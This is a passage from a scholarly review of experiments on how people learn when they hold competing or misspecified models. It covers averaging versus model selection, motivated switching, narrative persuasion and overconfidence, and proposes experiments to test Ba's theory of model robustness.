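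In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) ran a similar experiment with 193 students and got a very different result. He classified 68 per cent of them as averaging the models, 17 per cent as using the better-fitting one, and 15 per cent as not reacting to the evidence.

One possible reason is that Aina and Schneider displayed each model's prediction, while Qiao's subjects had to work it out. People who see two predictions on a screen may be inclined to pick one. Qiao registered a follow-up, *Preferences and competing models (Follow-up Study 1)* (2025), to test whether displaying the predictions changes the rule people use.

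The problems that Qiao chose also make averaging hard to identify. In all eight problems where the models conflict, a correct average leaves the subject's belief within three percentage points of where it started, so somebody who ignored the evidence would give almost the same answer. Qiao's statistical method can separate subjects who average from those who ignore the evidence only by the pattern of their errors and by a ninth problem in which the models are identical. The finding that few subjects chose the better-fitting model is better supported, since only about 6 per cent of answers came within two points of that model's prediction, compared with 33 per cent in Aina and Schneider's study. But even this share depends on the method, rising from 17 to 33 per cent of subjects if the types may differ in accuracy.

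The two experiments together show that averaging and selection are both common, and that the balance between them may depend on how the experimenter presents the models. Neither experiment supports the assumption that everyone averages or that everyone selects.

### What makes people switch

Qiao also gave subjects a reason to prefer one answer. In half the rounds, they earned 25 tokens instead of 5 if the computer had selected a particular urn. This bonus provided no evidence about which urn had been selected. Yet subjects who used the better-fitting model reported a probability for the higher-paying urn that was 8.4 percentage points higher with the bonus, compared with only 0.5 points higher for those who averaged.

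This seems to happen because a person who uses one model at a time can change her mind completely by switching models. In one problem, seven subjects first gave answers close to the predictions of the better-fitting model. When the payments changed, six of them moved close to the predictions of the other model, under which the better-paid urn was more likely. In Ba's theory, payoffs affect what the learner does and therefore which data she sees, but she compares models only by how well they fit. Qiao's subjects apparently also let their hopes influence the comparison.

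There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial, in *Competing Narratives in Action*, followed people during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that their beliefs about whether precautions worked switched after changes in the risk they perceived. Exposure to conflicting information influenced the switching. The economists explain the pattern with a theory in which beliefs are partly motivated. But perceived risk and new evidence can change together in a pandemic, so these data separate motives from learning less clearly than Qiao's.

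People may also act on one model while still doubting it. In Musolff and Zimmermann's experiment, participants valued companies as if one of two complex models were certainly correct, but when asked directly, they gave the other model some chance of being right. Ba describes a similar learner, who keeps track of two models but acts on one. The experiment does not test when accumulated evidence would make participants switch models, because they had only one hint about which model was correct and received no feedback between valuations.

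In other experiments, subjects get their models from somebody who wants to persuade them. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, found that an explanation's fit with the facts strongly affects whether people adopt it, and that persuaders tailor their explanations accordingly. According to the review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), such explanations changed subjects' predictions even when they knew that the persuader had a reason to mislead them. These findings support Ba's assumption that fit matters when people compare models, and suggest that which rival models a learner considers may depend on who is talking to her.

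The same review describes a more basic difficulty. Ambuehl and Huang tested whether people's beliefs about cause and effect could come from interpreting the data with a single causal diagram or a mixture of several. Their data were inconsistent with both. Some people may therefore lack the kind of model the theory requires, one that gives a consistent set of predictions for every action.

### Overconfident subjects and the world outside

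The subjects' actions did not affect the evidence in any of these experiments, whereas the overconfident artist's effort affects the evidence he sees. Ba adapted the artist's case from a theory by Heidhues and colleagues, who had predicted that such a person's learning can be self-defeating.

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested this in the laboratory. Subjects had to learn about an unknown feature of their environment from results that also depended on their own performance. In an example from Götte and Kozakiewicz's online appendix (2024), a subject's relative performance is 47.5 per cent, but he believes it is between 55 and 60. As predicted, overconfident subjects repeatedly chose the wrong action, misread the results, and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about the unknown feature. An earlier version, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2020),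 reports that overconfident subjects' learning differed significantly from that of unbiased subjects.

This is direct evidence that a wrong view of one's own ability can distort other beliefs. A second experiment on the same theory gives more mixed results. Subjects took tests that were marked incorrectly and had to learn how accurate the marker was. Overconfident subjects had a lower opinion of the marker, as the theory predicts, but the experimenters found no evidence that this came from the way the subjects learned. People who think highly of themselves might have started out more suspicious of markers.

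Both experiments study learning within one model. They test whether the artist would misjudge demand, but not whether he would keep his opinion of his talent if someone suggested a more accurate one.

### Two predictions without a test

Nobody seems to have tested Ba's condition that a model without traps is globally robust only if its prior tightness is at least 1/α. The experiments with explicit rival models come closest, but their subjects judged the models after a single ball or a single hint. The condition concerns where the Bayes factor settles after much more evidence, and a test would need many rounds and a model that subjects already use.

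An experimenter could give some subjects a model with five equally likely success rates and others a model with fifty, include the true rate in both, and offer everyone the true rate alone as the rival. If the subjects' threshold for switching were 20, the first group would never have a lasting reason to switch, because the Bayes factor would tend to 5. In the second group it would tend to 50, so everyone would eventually switch. But nobody has measured people's thresholds, which probably vary from person to person. The experimenter would have to estimate each subject's threshold in a separate task first, or vary the number of rates and look for a point at which that subject starts to switch.

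The asymmetry between overconfidence and underconfidence also seems to be untested. A test would need both overconfident and underconfident subjects, and they would have to choose their own effort and be able to replace their view of themselves with a better one. The artist's problem would be suitable if some subjects started out believing their talent was 2 and others believing it was 0. Ba's theory predicts that only the first group can keep its false belief.

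Assigning subjects a number would remove self-esteem from the experiment, which would help test the theorem but be less useful for explaining overconfidence in ordinary life. Qiao's subjects moved towards the model that predicted higher earnings for them. If people also lean towards models in which they look better, overconfidence could outlast underconfidence even where both produce equally informative data.
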